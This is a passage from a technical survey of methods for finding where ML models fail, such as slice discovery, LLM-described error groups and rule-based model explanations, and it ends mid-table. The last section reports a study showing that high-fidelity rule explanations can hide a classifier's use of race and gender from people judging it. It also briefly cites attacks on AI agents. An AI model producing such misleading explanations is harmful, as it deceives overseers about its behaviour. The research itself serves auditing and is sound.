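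The researchers ran MCSD on 886 test cases from Domino's benchmark. Of MCSD's ten most typical images, 47% to 61% belonged to the planted group, depending on how the group had been planted, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. PlaneSpot came last, at 18% to 29%, although it had led in its own paper. The two comparisons used different planted groups and scoring. The newer one also used CLIP embeddings, whereas Plumb and colleagues had built PlaneSpot on the classifier's own numbers. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which program to choose for another model.

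The four programs ranked in nearly the same order on compactness as on the planted groups, which supports compactness as a measure of coherence. MCSD's high compactness is weak evidence in its favor, because the program searches for compact groups. The groups it returned from real data are more convincing. Among the blond people, the sampled images were all of men. In street scenes, the group for pedestrians consisted of night images, and the detector scored 53.8 on it, compared with 71.4 overall. Adding more images of the kinds the researchers had found to the portrait model's training data raised its accuracy in its worst group from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random images raised it only to 42.4%.

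### Changing what counts as close

A general embedding such as CLIP's reflects how images look and how people describe them, which may have little to do with why a particular model fails. CB-SLICE, a program by Konforti and colleagues, instead uses the concepts that a model predicts as a step towards its answer, so it needs a model built to predict them. It takes only the inputs that the model got wrong. For each class, it selects the concepts that would change the answer most if altered, and clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. It also favours groups whose members share the same true concepts, so that each group tends to contain one kind of mistake.

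One group that CB-SLICE found consists of land birds that the model misclassified as waterbirds. The model had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. Background probably doesn't fully explain the errors, because the model was right on about 80% of the photographs of land birds over water, a standard example of a weak group. A search by appearance could have grouped these photographs with those of other birds on lakes, leaving the tester with only part of the explanation.

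Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with two known weak groups each. In models that learned concepts and answers together, 83% to 100% of the most typical images in CB-SLICE's best-matching groups belonged to the known groups, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino. The comparison favours CB-SLICE because its competitors had to sort correct predictions as well as errors, and because the list of concepts always included the attributes that define the known groups, such as the background behind a bird. Without a concept for the background, CB-SLICE would have difficulty finding those groups, just as methods for tables do when the relevant column is missing. The researchers say the method requires complete concept labels. They judged the groups that matched no known weakness only by looking at examples.

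Clustering embeddings of whole images may not group similar errors together when the model has to find several objects in each image. For example, a detector may find five pedestrians in a street scene and miss a sixth who is half hidden behind a bicycle. The embedding describes the whole scene, so images with this failure need not lie near each other. Instead of clustering in such cases, *GH-ESD* uses a language model to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which takes images as input, estimates the probability that the condition holds for each marked object. The method keeps a condition if the error rate rises with that probability.

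To test GH-ESD, three computer-vision researchers studied the errors of four object detectors on about 12,000 images and listed 21 recurring kinds of failure. Annotators then matched individual objects to these kinds. Of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each kind, 73% belonged to it. HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, reached 63%, and a clustering method that marks a whole image as wrong if any object in it is wrong reached 28%. For "faces partially hidden by objects", looking at single faces rather than whole images raised the share from 60% to 80%. The conditions that the language model proposed from general knowledge scored 62% on their own, and those it drew from the images scored 21%. GH-ESD therefore works best on failures that a well-informed person might have guessed, and it could easily miss an unusual fault specific to one model.

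A person can also decide directly which cases belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which an annotator sees one case at a time and says whether it belongs to the same group as earlier ones. The program learns from each answer and usually selects the case whose classification is most uncertain as the next one to show. The test used online comments, embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and existing labels in place of a person's answers. For one group, "disagree", a small neural network distinguished members from non-members with 85.8% accuracy after 250 of 12,504 possible answers.

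That is a large saving, but the network needed careful tuning, and a simpler classifier on the same embeddings took 3,500 answers to reach 81.0%. The accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the group. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Someone also has to supply the first examples, so the method helps complete a group that a person has begun to suspect exists.

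### What the embedding leaves out

All these searches except GH-ESD depend on how close inputs are to each other, which varies with the network used to measure it. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering fixed and changed only the embedding. On photographs with simulated predictions, the planted group made up an average of 57% of the top ten images with CLIP, 48% with a network trained only on images, and 34% with an untrained network. On brain recordings, adding the doctors' reports to the training raised the share from 53% to 70%.

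With trained models, the classifier's own internal numbers did nearly 15 points worse than CLIP on photographs. The difference was much smaller for groups with a tied attribute. A model that relies on chest drains has to detect them, so its internal numbers separate X-rays with a drain from those without. But if a model never learned to distinguish a rare kind of image, its internal numbers may not separate those images from the rest.

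An outside network is not always better. Domino with CLIP found fewer blind spots than Spotlight with the classifier's own numbers on the drawings of shapes, but more on photographs. Plumb and colleagues traced part of the reversal to CLIP's training images, which were much more like the photographs than the drawings. All the programs had more trouble with blind spots that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. Two drawings with the same shapes in different places can look nearly the same to a network that mainly detects which shapes are present.

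Texts show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues could identify comments about women or Christians accurately after a few hundred answers, because such comments tend to share words. For groups based on readers' reactions, such as "sad", accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers. People can find comments sad for many reasons, and those comments need not use similar words.

Hospitals use different machines and settings, and developers of medical imaging networks often train them to ignore these differences so that a model will work in more than one hospital. A 2026 paper on chest X-rays raises a stronger objection, that this training removes the signal needed to find failures. If a model fails on images from one scanner, but the embedding doesn't distinguish that scanner from others, the failures are scattered among the successes and form no cluster. For example, MCSD found a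 group of X-rays of healthy patients on which the model was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 91.0% for all healthy patients. The images sampled from this group all showed the chest from the left side, so an embedding trained to ignore the angle of the X-ray would have hidden the group.

Trying several embeddings is a partial safeguard. MCSD found weak groups of blond people, with accuracies between 29% and 34%, using each of the three networks its designers tried. But all three were trained on general collections of images, so they may share the same gaps. Clustering can also fail when the embedding is good. When Plumb and colleagues looked at two-dimensional maps of well-known datasets, several documented blind spots stood apart, but many were small or oddly shaped. A standard clustering program would probably not have returned them, though a person looking at the map might have noticed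 them.

### Planted groups and real ones

A high benchmark score means that a program can find the groups the benchmark's designers planted. If a model has ten weak groups and the testers know of only two, a program that finds just those two scores 100%, and a program gets no credit for finding any of the other eight. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by simulating predictions with errors scattered at random outside the planted group, which makes the score clearer but the test less like real use. The benchmark for GH-ESD goes further by replacing every prediction outside its defined groups with the correct answer, which removes most of the misleading errors that would occur in practice.

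Planted groups may also be easier to find than natural ones. Designers build them from attributes that someone has already labelled, so they are groups that people can name. Training on wrong labels can make a model fail almost completely within a group, whereas a natural weakness may lower its accuracy by a few points. Plumb and colleagues consider it an open question whether blind spots planted this way differ from natural ones. Planting can also fail. Of their 90 photograph classifiers, 25 did not learn all the intended blind spots, and they left those out. According to the MCSD paper, the models in Domino's benchmark did better than average on several of the groups that were supposed to be weak.

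The usual score also counts only how many of a group's ten most typical images are right, so a program could get a perfect score with ten rainy-night images even if the rest of the group were images of dry weather. The score doesn't measure whether people draw correct conclusions from the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot return, which researchers have tested separately. Settings such as $\gamma$ are also easier to choose on a benchmark, where the right answer is known. On the drawings, two settings of Spotlight had nearly the same average score but were good at finding blind spots of different sizes, so a tester who uses only one may miss blind spots that the other would have found.

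Finding few or no groups is therefore poor evidence that a model has few weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give a "false sense of security" and advise testers to keep running ordinary evaluations on accurately labelled, representative data.

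## Groups named by a language model

A clustering program sorts photographs or texts into groups, but someone still has to describe what the members of each group have in common. Domino attaches a phrase to each of its groups, but *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) notes that automatic phrases for groups of images have often been nonsensical. Language models can write fuller descriptions and can also judge whether a description fits a new case. Researchers now use them for both, mostly to find weaknesses in other language models, whose test cases are already texts.

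### From test questions to a tree of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score for each of the model's answers. For example, it reports that on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the small model GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that require trigonometry. Newer models have surpassed both scores.

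The program, also called EvalTree, builds a tree of skills in four steps:

1. A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires, leaving out the details of the question.
2. A neural network turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into between two and ten groups, using the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, ideally down to single questions.
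4. Starting from the smallest groups, the language model sums up the descriptions inside each larger group in one phrase, which should cover all of them and add nothing.

EvalTree clusters the skill phrases, not the questions, so two problems about a ladder against a wall can end up far apart if one needs Pythagoras's theorem and the other needs calculus. But each question gets only one place in the tree. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) disabled selected parts of three language models to see which of ten abilities each of ten common benchmarks required. Most benchmarks required several abilities, and datasets with similar labels required different mixtures. A word problem about probability may need careful reading as well as counting, so a model's failures on such problems may have little to do with the skill in the label.

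EvalTree uses the tested model's scores only after the tree is complete. It then checks whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold that the user sets, without correcting for the number of groups it tests. With a threshold of 40% and the usual 5% significance level, a group of 100 questions qualifies if the model answers at most 31 correctly, and a group of 20 qualifies if it answers at most three correctly.

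EvalTree reports a qualifying group only if every subgroup directly below it that has at least 20 questions also qualifies. Otherwise it continues down the tree. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that does badly in algebra overall but well on the four basic operations. Reporting "algebra" would hide the real weakness, which might be abstract algebra.

### Flat lists and lists of differences

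Two earlier methods, QualEval and Skill-Slices, sort questions into a single level of skills. Zeng and colleagues rebuilt QualEval for comparison. In their version, a language model reads the questions in batches of 20, lists the skills they need, and merges the lists until 20 skills remain. It then rates how relevant each skill is to each question, and an optimisation step assigns every question to two skills. The method reports the skills with the lowest accuracy as weaknesses.

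Assigning two skills is more realistic than assigning one, but the user has to choose the number of skills beforehand, which sets the level of detail. A category as broad as "solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations" can't reveal that the model fails with one particular technique.

TextDiff describes how two collections of text differ. Zeng and colleagues adapted it by showing a language model 50 questions that the tested model had failed and 50 it had solved, and asking for 20 weaknesses that might explain the difference. They then had a language model check which questions in the full set fit each proposed weakness, and kept the weaknesses where the tested model's accuracy on the matching questions was lowest.

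This approach uses the errors from the start, but the language model is given only 100 of several thousand questions and can propose a weakness that the tested model doesn't have. For example, TextDiff reported matrices and determinants as one of ten weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B, but the model scored 60% on held-out questions about them, compared with 48.7% overall. There may have been only a few such questions, though.

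### How well EvalTree did

Zeng and colleagues compared the three methods in three ways. They first measured how badly the tested model did on held-out questions that fit each method's descriptions. The model scored lowest on the questions that fit EvalTree's descriptions, both on MATH and on a collection of real requests to a chatbot.

The next comparison used an invented model with ten known weaknesses. The model had a 70% chance of correctly answering a question that touched none of them. In the version below, each weakness a question touched divided that chance by five, to 14% for one weakness and 2.8% for two. Precision here is the share of a reported weakness's questions that belong to a real weakness, averaged over the reported weaknesses. Recall is the share of a real weakness's questions that fit at least one reported description, averaged over the real weaknesses.

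| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% |
| QualEval | 35% | 99.8% |
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% |

QualEval's descriptions were so broad that they covered nearly every question in the real weaknesses but also many questions outside them. One of the real weaknesses was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. EvalTree named the formulas, while the other methods mentioned only polynomials, equations and their roots.

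For the last comparison, the researchers generated 128 practice questions aimed at the reported weaknesses and trained the tested model on them. With EvalTree's list, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, a gain 2.5 times that from general mathematics practice. A programming model's score on a benchmark of data-science tasks rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. With a different clustering program, the MATH result was slightly better but the programming result was 3.5 points worse, so how the tree is built can matter.

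The training result is the most convincing of the three because it is based on correct answers to new questions. In the other two comparisons, GPT-4o mini both wrote EvalTree's descriptions and labelled which questions fit them. If it consistently misjudged what some kind of question requires, neither comparison would reveal the error.

### A weakness that came from the voters

On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers to the same request. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree to group these requests and ranked 64 models in each group. In one group, described as "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models. Someone who relied on that description would conclude that GPT-4 handles sensitive subjects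 badly.

An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests in this group as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the site. When exactly one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time in this group, compared with 51% across the site. The stronger models often refused such requests and lost the vote. The weakness therefore came largely from how people had voted, and training GPT-4 to win those votes would have made it worse.

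The grouping was useful here because it brought the odd results together. But GPT-4o mini had written the group's description as a summary of skills, and nothing in it suggested toxic requests. The researchers discovered the cause only by reading the requests.

### A description picks out its own cases

EvalTree, like Domino, forms each group before describing it. That description then defines a second group, which consists of every case that fits the description. The two groups may differ, and an operator can use only the second because they have only the description.

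Suppose that a search of the invented pedestrian detector's test images returns a cluster of 40, on which the detector is wrong 24 times. Thirty of the images show a person under an umbrella, so a language model names the cluster "pedestrian with an umbrella". But 120 test images fit that description, and 90 of them are outside the cluster. For a cluster $C$ and the set $D$ of all cases that fit the description,

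$$\text{precision}=\frac{|C\cap D|}{|D|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|C\cap D|}{|C|}$$

The precision is 30/120, or 25%, and the recall is 30/40, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, which equals twice their product divided by their sum and is high only when both are high. The next table compares three possible names for the same cluster.

| Description | Images that fit | Of these, in the cluster | Precision | Recall | F1 | Detector wrong |
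|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with an umbrella | 120 | 30 | 25% | 75% | 38% | 22.5% |
| Pedestrian with an umbrella at night | 36 | 27 | 75% | 67.5% | 71% | 55.6% |
| Child with an umbrella at night | 10 | 10 | 100% | 25% | 40% | 70% |

The cluster's error rate is 60%. A driver who receives that figure with the shortest description will expect the detector to fail on most umbrellas, but it fails on fewer than a quarter. The narrowest description, "child with an umbrella at night", is accurate about the images it covers but leaves out three quarters of the cluster, including most of its errors. The tester should therefore report the error rate for all images that fit the description (the last column), not the cluster's error rate.

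A common shortcut is to check whether most members of the cluster fit the description. In the example, 75% do, but the shortest description is still misleading. Johnson and colleagues tested the shortcut with 15 computer-science students, who looked at groups of 20 photographs that Domino and PlaneSpot selected from an object detector's results. The students described where they thought the detector did badly and marked the photographs that fitted their description. The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the accuracy was more than 20 points below the detector's average for that kind of object.

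Of the descriptions Johnson and colleagues could check, 61% were correct. The share was 60% among those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, so a better fit did not make a description more likely to be correct. They suggest this is because the search looks for groups with many errors, and so may pick out the failures from a kind of image that the model usually handles well. In the umbrella example, the detector is wrong on 20 of the 30 umbrella images inside the cluster but on seven of the 90 outside it.

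The study also found that a group often doesn't have one obvious name. Three students saw each group, and all three wrote equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups, even though the pictures were of simple things such as trains and broccoli. A language model can produce a single description for every group, but that description isn't necessarily the right one.

EvalTree used two ways to decide where a new question belongs. In some tests, GPT-4o mini read the description and answered yes or no. In others, the program embedded the new question's skill phrase and moved down the tree, choosing the nearest cluster at each step, without using the descriptions. Accuracy measured the second way is correct for the cluster, but a user who has only its description needs the first method.

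### Starting from the description

A tester can avoid the mismatch by writing the description first. Yang and colleagues, who had criticised searches for depending on recorded attributes, built SemSlicer to do this. Its user supplies a word or phrase, such as "Muslim", and a collection of texts. SemSlicer turns the phrase into a question ("Is the text related to Muslim?"), which a large language model or the user can improve. The large model can also answer the question for eight sample texts. A smaller, cheaper model then receives the question and the samples and answers yes or no for every text in the collection.

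A search for the words "muslim" and "islam" would miss a comment about religious ties to Saudi Arabia, which SemSlicer included in its group. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the sentences about a hotel's location. Searching for a longer list of words, written after reading many of the sentences, found 65%. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling 6,000 online comments for one description costs $1.70 with SemSlicer and $432 with paid annotators.

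SemSlicer tests a suspicion that somebody already has, so it needs another method, or a person, to propose the description. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, combine the two steps. At each branch of a tree, a language model reads the questions and their correct answers, but not the tested models' answers, and proposes several ways to divide them. One proposal might be by subject and another by the number of steps in the solution. The language model then assigns every question to a group under each proposal. Only at this point does the program look at the scores, to choose the division that separates them best. For a single model, it measures this as

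$$\text{gain}=V(B)-\sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{|B|}V(B_k)$$

where $V(B)$ is the variance of the model's scores on all the questions at the branch, and $B_1, B_2$ and so on are the proposed groups. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing them into two halves with 100% and 60% correct reduces the average variance to 0.12, a gain of 0.04, while two halves with 80% each give no gain. With several models, the program also favours divisions that bring out differences between them, and it penalises very uneven group sizes.

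Chen and colleagues built trees from half the questions and tested them on the other half, using five models and four benchmarks. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the weak groups that TIDE selected were further below the model's average than EvalTree's. When the researchers chose among the language model's proposals at random, the average shortfall dropped from 13.6 points to 1.5. A language model can therefore propose many sensible ways to divide a benchmark, but most are only weakly related to where the tested model fails.

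The trees can also compare models. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many subjects, GPT-5.4 scored 85.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.2%, but on the group of questions that involve reasoning about anatomical structures, they scored 61.9% and 81.0%. Those percentages are consistent with a group of 21 questions, in which case the difference would be four answers.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clusters tasks by which of 18 language models pass or fail them, without using the text of the questions. Tasks that the same models fail therefore end up together even if their subjects differ. When the other models' results were used to predict one model's failures, a task it failed ranked as riskier than one it passed about 88% of the time. But pass and fail patterns contain no words, so the groups still need descriptions, which again have to be matched to the clusters.

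### Errors in automatic labels

If the description comes first, the group's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the labels. Yang and colleagues checked SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known from annotators, the way the data had been written, or product categories. Its best fully automatic version had an average F1 score of 72%, which rose to 76% when a person edited the questions. Results varied widely between groups. The table shows four of them, with the accuracy of the model under test on the known members and on the texts that SemSlicer selected.

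| Group | F1 of the labels | Accuracy, known members | Accuracy, SemSlicer's selection | Accuracy, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 97% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 69.8% |
| Hate-speech tests about disabled people | 67% | 47.3% | 48.7% | 69.4% |
| Hate-speech tests about gay people | 70% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| Online comments about women | 43% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 93.5% |

Even poor labels often gave nearly the right accuracy for the group. Seven of the 26 groups were significantly weaker than average. SemSlicer's selections identified all seven and wrongly flagged one more, the tests about gay people. The labels for that group were slightly better than those for disabled people, a group that was classified correctly, so the F1 score alone doesn't show whether a group's accuracy is reliable. It also matters which texts are mislabeled, because a group will look worse than it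 is if the selection wrongly leaves out texts that the model handles well.

Some of SemSlicer's apparent errors were probably mistakes by the annotators. Yang and colleagues reviewed 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a group but the annotators had not, taken from four groups with many such disagreements. They judged that 24 did belong, such as comments that mentioned "scripture" without the word "Christian". The researchers had built the program they were judging, but their examples are plausible and make it harder to say how accurate the labels are.

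A correct label can also fail to capture what the user meant, and people often work out what they meant only after seeing which texts a description selects. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words such as "she". The labels were correct, but the researcher wanted texts about an imbalance of power between men and women. A second search, with "power imbalance" in the description, returned texts that the researcher mostly agreed belonged in the group.

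These tests used language models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues argue that current models are good enough to propose groups and assign questions to them. Their evidence is the experiment with random choices, but both sides of that experiment used the same proposals and labels, so it doesn't measure how often the labels are right.

Newer systems can still give badly wrong results when a language model also judges whether the tested system failed. Saban examined 630 records of attacks on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The attack success rate based on a language model's labels differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate in actual execution. With labels that far off, a tester would be unable to tell groups the system handles well from groups it handles badly, however well the group descriptions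 fitted. Where a tester can run the code or check the answer directly, a language model should only assign cases to groups, not judge whether the system failed.

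## Rules that state what the model does in each region

Several methods divide the inputs into regions and give a rule or formula for the model's output in each one. The rule or formula describes the output whether or not it is right, so a tester doesn't need the correct answers, or a language model to supply them.

### Matching the model where it is wrong

Testers judge such an account by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the account and the model give the same output:

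$$\text{fidelity}(E)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[E(x_i)=B(x_i)\right]$$

Here $B(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $i$, $E(x_i)$ is the output the account predicts, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use the correct answer.

Suppose that 80 of the invented detector's 200 rainy-night images contain a pedestrian. The detector reports a pedestrian in 22 images and is right about 21 of them, so it makes 60 errors: 59 missed pedestrians and one false alarm. The rule "on rainy nights the detector reports no pedestrian" matches the detector's output on 178 images, a fidelity of 89%. Those 178 images include 59 of the 60 that the detector gets wrong. The rule "on rainy nights the detector reports a pedestrian whenever there is one" describes a perfect detector, but its fidelity is only 70%. A driver is safer with the first rule, because it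 shows that the lack of a report on a rainy night is weak evidence that no pedestrian is there.

Like accuracy, fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when the rules don't match the model anywhere in one region. Rules that matched the detector on every image except the rainy-night ones would still have a fidelity of 98%.

### Two-level decision sets

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, present a program called BETA that writes rules on two levels. An outer condition names a region, and inner rules give the model's output within it. Each rule has three parts $(q, s, c)$: if an input meets the outer condition $q$ and the inner condition $s$, the model's output should be $c$. A set of such rules for the detector's 1,500 night images might look like this:

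| Region | If the image shows | Detector's output | Images | Rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy night | a bright upright shape | pedestrian | 25 | 20 |
| Rainy night | no bright upright shape | no pedestrian | 175 | 173 |
| Dry night | a person within 30 metres | pedestrian | 500 | 480 |
| Dry night | nobody | no pedestrian | 680 | 678 |

The other 120 images show a person farther away on a dry night, and no rule applies to them. For inputs that no rule covers, BETA uses the output the model gives most often on those inputs. The detector reports no pedestrian in 82 of the 120 images and a pedestrian in 38, so the default is "no pedestrian", which matches the detector on the 82. Altogether, the account matches the detector on 1,433 of the 1,500 images, or 95.5%. Where several rules apply to an input, BETA uses the one that matches the model's output most often.

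To find the rules, BETA collects candidate conditions by frequent-pattern mining, the technique that DivExplorer uses. It then looks for the set of rules $R$ with the highest weighted sum $\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i f_i(R)$, where the five terms reward:

- few disagreements with the model,
- few inputs to which two rules apply,
- many inputs to which at least one rule applies,
- few conditions in total,
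- little use of the same feature in both an outer condition and its inner rules.

The user also sets limits on the number of rules, the number of regions and the length of any condition. Finding the best set of rules is impractical with many candidates, so BETA starts with one rule and keeps making changes while they clearly improve the sum. This guarantees only that the sum will be at least about a fifth of the best possible value.

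The weights $\lambda_i$ matter because the terms conflict. A fifth rule in the example, "dry night, a person farther away: no pedestrian", would make the rules cover all 1,500 images. It would also add 38 disagreements, because BETA counts disagreements only where a rule applies. It would not change any predictions, because the default already gives the same output.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues tested BETA on a neural network that classified people as depressed or healthy, using the records of about 33,000 people. BETA's rules agreed with the network on about 85% of cases with five regions. LIME, which explains single predictions by fitting a simple formula around each one, needed about 20 regions to match that. But BETA's rules averaged ten conditions each at that level of agreement, which is a lot to remember.

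The researchers then gave each of 33 people one of three accounts of the network and asked them five questions. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with BETA rules whose outer conditions used the features in the question.

| Account | Correct answers | Average time per question |
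|---|---|---|
| BETA, two-level rules | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Flat set of rules | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Ordered list ("if, else if") | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| BETA, adapted to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

In an ordered list, a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does, which probably explains the slow answers. The differences in accuracy are less certain. If the three groups were equal in size, BETA's lead over the flat rules is about three answers out of 55. The questions also tested whether people could read the rules, and someone who reads them perfectly will still mispredict the network wherever the rules are wrong about it.

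Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) developed the approach further as MUSE in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. *Incremental XAI* objects that MUSE may use different attributes in each region, which gives users more to remember.

### A linear formula in each region

Rules suit a model that chooses between a few outputs, but for a model that predicts a number, a formula is often shorter. Suppose that a model's forecast of daily bike rentals rises by 100 for each degree between 5 and 25 °C, then falls by 60 for each degree up to 35 °C. The best single straight line rises by about 59 per degree and accounts for 75% of the variation in the forecasts, a share called $R^2$. However, it keeps rising above 25 °C, where the forecasts fall. Two lines that meet at 25 °C reproduce the forecasts exactly.

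GLEAMS, a program by Visani and colleagues, finds such divisions automatically. It spreads sample points evenly over the possible inputs, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. If the fit is poor, it splits the inputs in two at some value of one feature and fits a formula to each part. It keeps splitting each region until $R^2$ exceeds 0.95 or too few points remain. The coefficients of a region's formula show how each feature affects the output there.

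GLEAMS also computes each feature's overall importance by averaging the absolute values of its coefficients, weighted by region size. Using absolute values keeps opposite effects from canceling out. In the bike example, temperature would have an importance of (20 × 100 + 10 × 60) / 30, or about 87 rentals per degree.

GLEAMS had mixed results in tests. Visani and colleagues compared each method's ranking of features with the features' measured effect on a neural network's predictions. Within regions, on data about wine, the correlation was 0.77 for GLEAMS, 0.51 for LIME and 0.53 for SHAP, another method for explaining single predictions. On house sales, it was −0.19 for GLEAMS and 0.63 and 0.82 for the other two. The researchers attribute the low score to the larger number of features, and expect more sample points to help. GLEAMS also requires every feature to be a continuous number, so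 it can't use a yes/no attribute such as rain. And its evenly spread sample points include combinations that never occur, such as midwinter daylight hours with midsummer heat, where the quality of the fit hardly matters.

Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*, split the data by what each feature contributes to the predictions. They first use a method such as LIME to estimate the contribution $c_j^i$ of feature $i$ to the prediction for each input $j$. For every possible split of the data into a left part $L$ and a right part $R$ by the value of feature $i$, they compute

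$$G=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{j\in L}c_j^i-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}c_j^i$$

and choose the split where $G$ is farthest from zero. They repeat this within each part to grow a tree, remove the weakest branches, and use held-out data to decide how many to keep.

One of their trees describes a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92% accuracy on test data. The most important words in the tree were "posting", "rutgers" and "com", which happened to be more common in one set of posts. The test posts came from the same collection and had the same imbalance, so the accuracy score did not reveal the problem. However, the researchers had no measure of the tree's fidelity or estimate of how certain its splits were.

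### Cases grouped by which features matter

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases into cohorts in which the same features matter to a similar degree. In the paper's example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have had it. A feature is important for a patient if a small change in it would alter the prediction. On average, age is more important than family history, but this average hides three patterns. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few affected relatives, and neither matters for older patients.

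CohEx picks random cases as centres and forms cohorts by assigning every other case to the nearest centre. It computes the importance of the features within each cohort, moves the boundaries so that members of a cohort have more similar importance scores, and repeats both steps until the result stops improving. It then starts again from other centres and keeps the best result.

CohEx recomputes the scores because LIME and SHAP may use inputs from outside the cohort. Two models that behave identically for older patients could then get different explanations for those patients. To test this, Meng and colleagues replaced some of a model's outputs outside each cohort with random values and measured how much the explanation for the cohort changed. On bike-rental data, the change was 0.50 for CohEx and between 2.5 and 3.6 for three other methods.

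A cohort explanation gives an operator less information than a rule does. The operator may learn that age matters for a patient, but can't work out the model's output from that.

### Regimes taken from inside a network

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) takes its regions from the structure of a neural network. In a common type of network, each internal unit is either on or off for a given input, and one linear formula gives the output for all inputs that turn on the same units. A deep network has so many on/off patterns that nearly every input may have its own, so REALM trains a smaller network to imitate the original and clusters the smaller network's patterns into a chosen number of regimes. For each regime, it then fits one linear formula for the output and a further formula that shows which features place an input in that regime.

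The same feature can have opposite effects in different regimes. In one run on median house prices in small census areas of California, the coefficient for house age was +0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another. In a model that classifies forests, the coefficient for one soil type changed from −7.77 to +7.76. A single formula for all the data would blend these effects and might make the feature seem unimportant.

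REALM fits its formulas mainly to the correct answers, while BETA and GLEAMS fit theirs to the model's outputs. REALM is therefore a new model that can replace the original, and it makes its own errors. When predicting hourly bike rentals, its typical error was 142 bikes, compared with 89 for the original network and 203 for a single linear formula.

| Method | Account of each region | Explains or replaces the model |
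|---|---|---|
| BETA, MUSE | If-then rules for the output | Explains |
| GLEAMS | Linear formula for the output | Explains |
| Recursive partitioning | Features whose contribution changes | Explains |
| CohEx | Importance of each feature | Explains |
| REALM | Linear formula for the correct answer | Replaces |

An operator who replaces the network with REALM does not have to worry about fidelity, because REALM's formulas produce the predictions. For the house prices, though, REALM used 150 regimes, each with a formula of eight features. The formula for assigning census areas to regimes also reproduced the assignments poorly, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A person could check any one prediction but could hardly understand the model as a whole.

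### High fidelity with the wrong features

For methods that explain an existing model, high fidelity is weaker evidence than it seems. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves that an account can match a model on every input and still mislead people about it. In the proof, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The model outputs 1 when $x_2\ge 0$, and the account predicts 1 when $x_1\ge 0$. Fidelity is 100%, although the account names a feature that the model never uses. If the model should not use $x_2$, because it is race for example, people could not tell from the account that it does. Real features are seldom identical, but several together can stand in for another, as postcode and income can for race.

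The researchers tested the effect on people with a model for bail decisions, which predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should use. The students unanimously rejected race and gender, and most often chose prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most often chose. It predicted 83% of held-out cases correctly.

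They then used a modified version of MUSE to write three sets of rules for this classifier. They could exclude race and gender from the candidate conditions and add a reward for including the features the students wanted. Each of 41 students saw either one set of rules or the classifier itself, which also consisted of readable rules, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

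| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First set of rules | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
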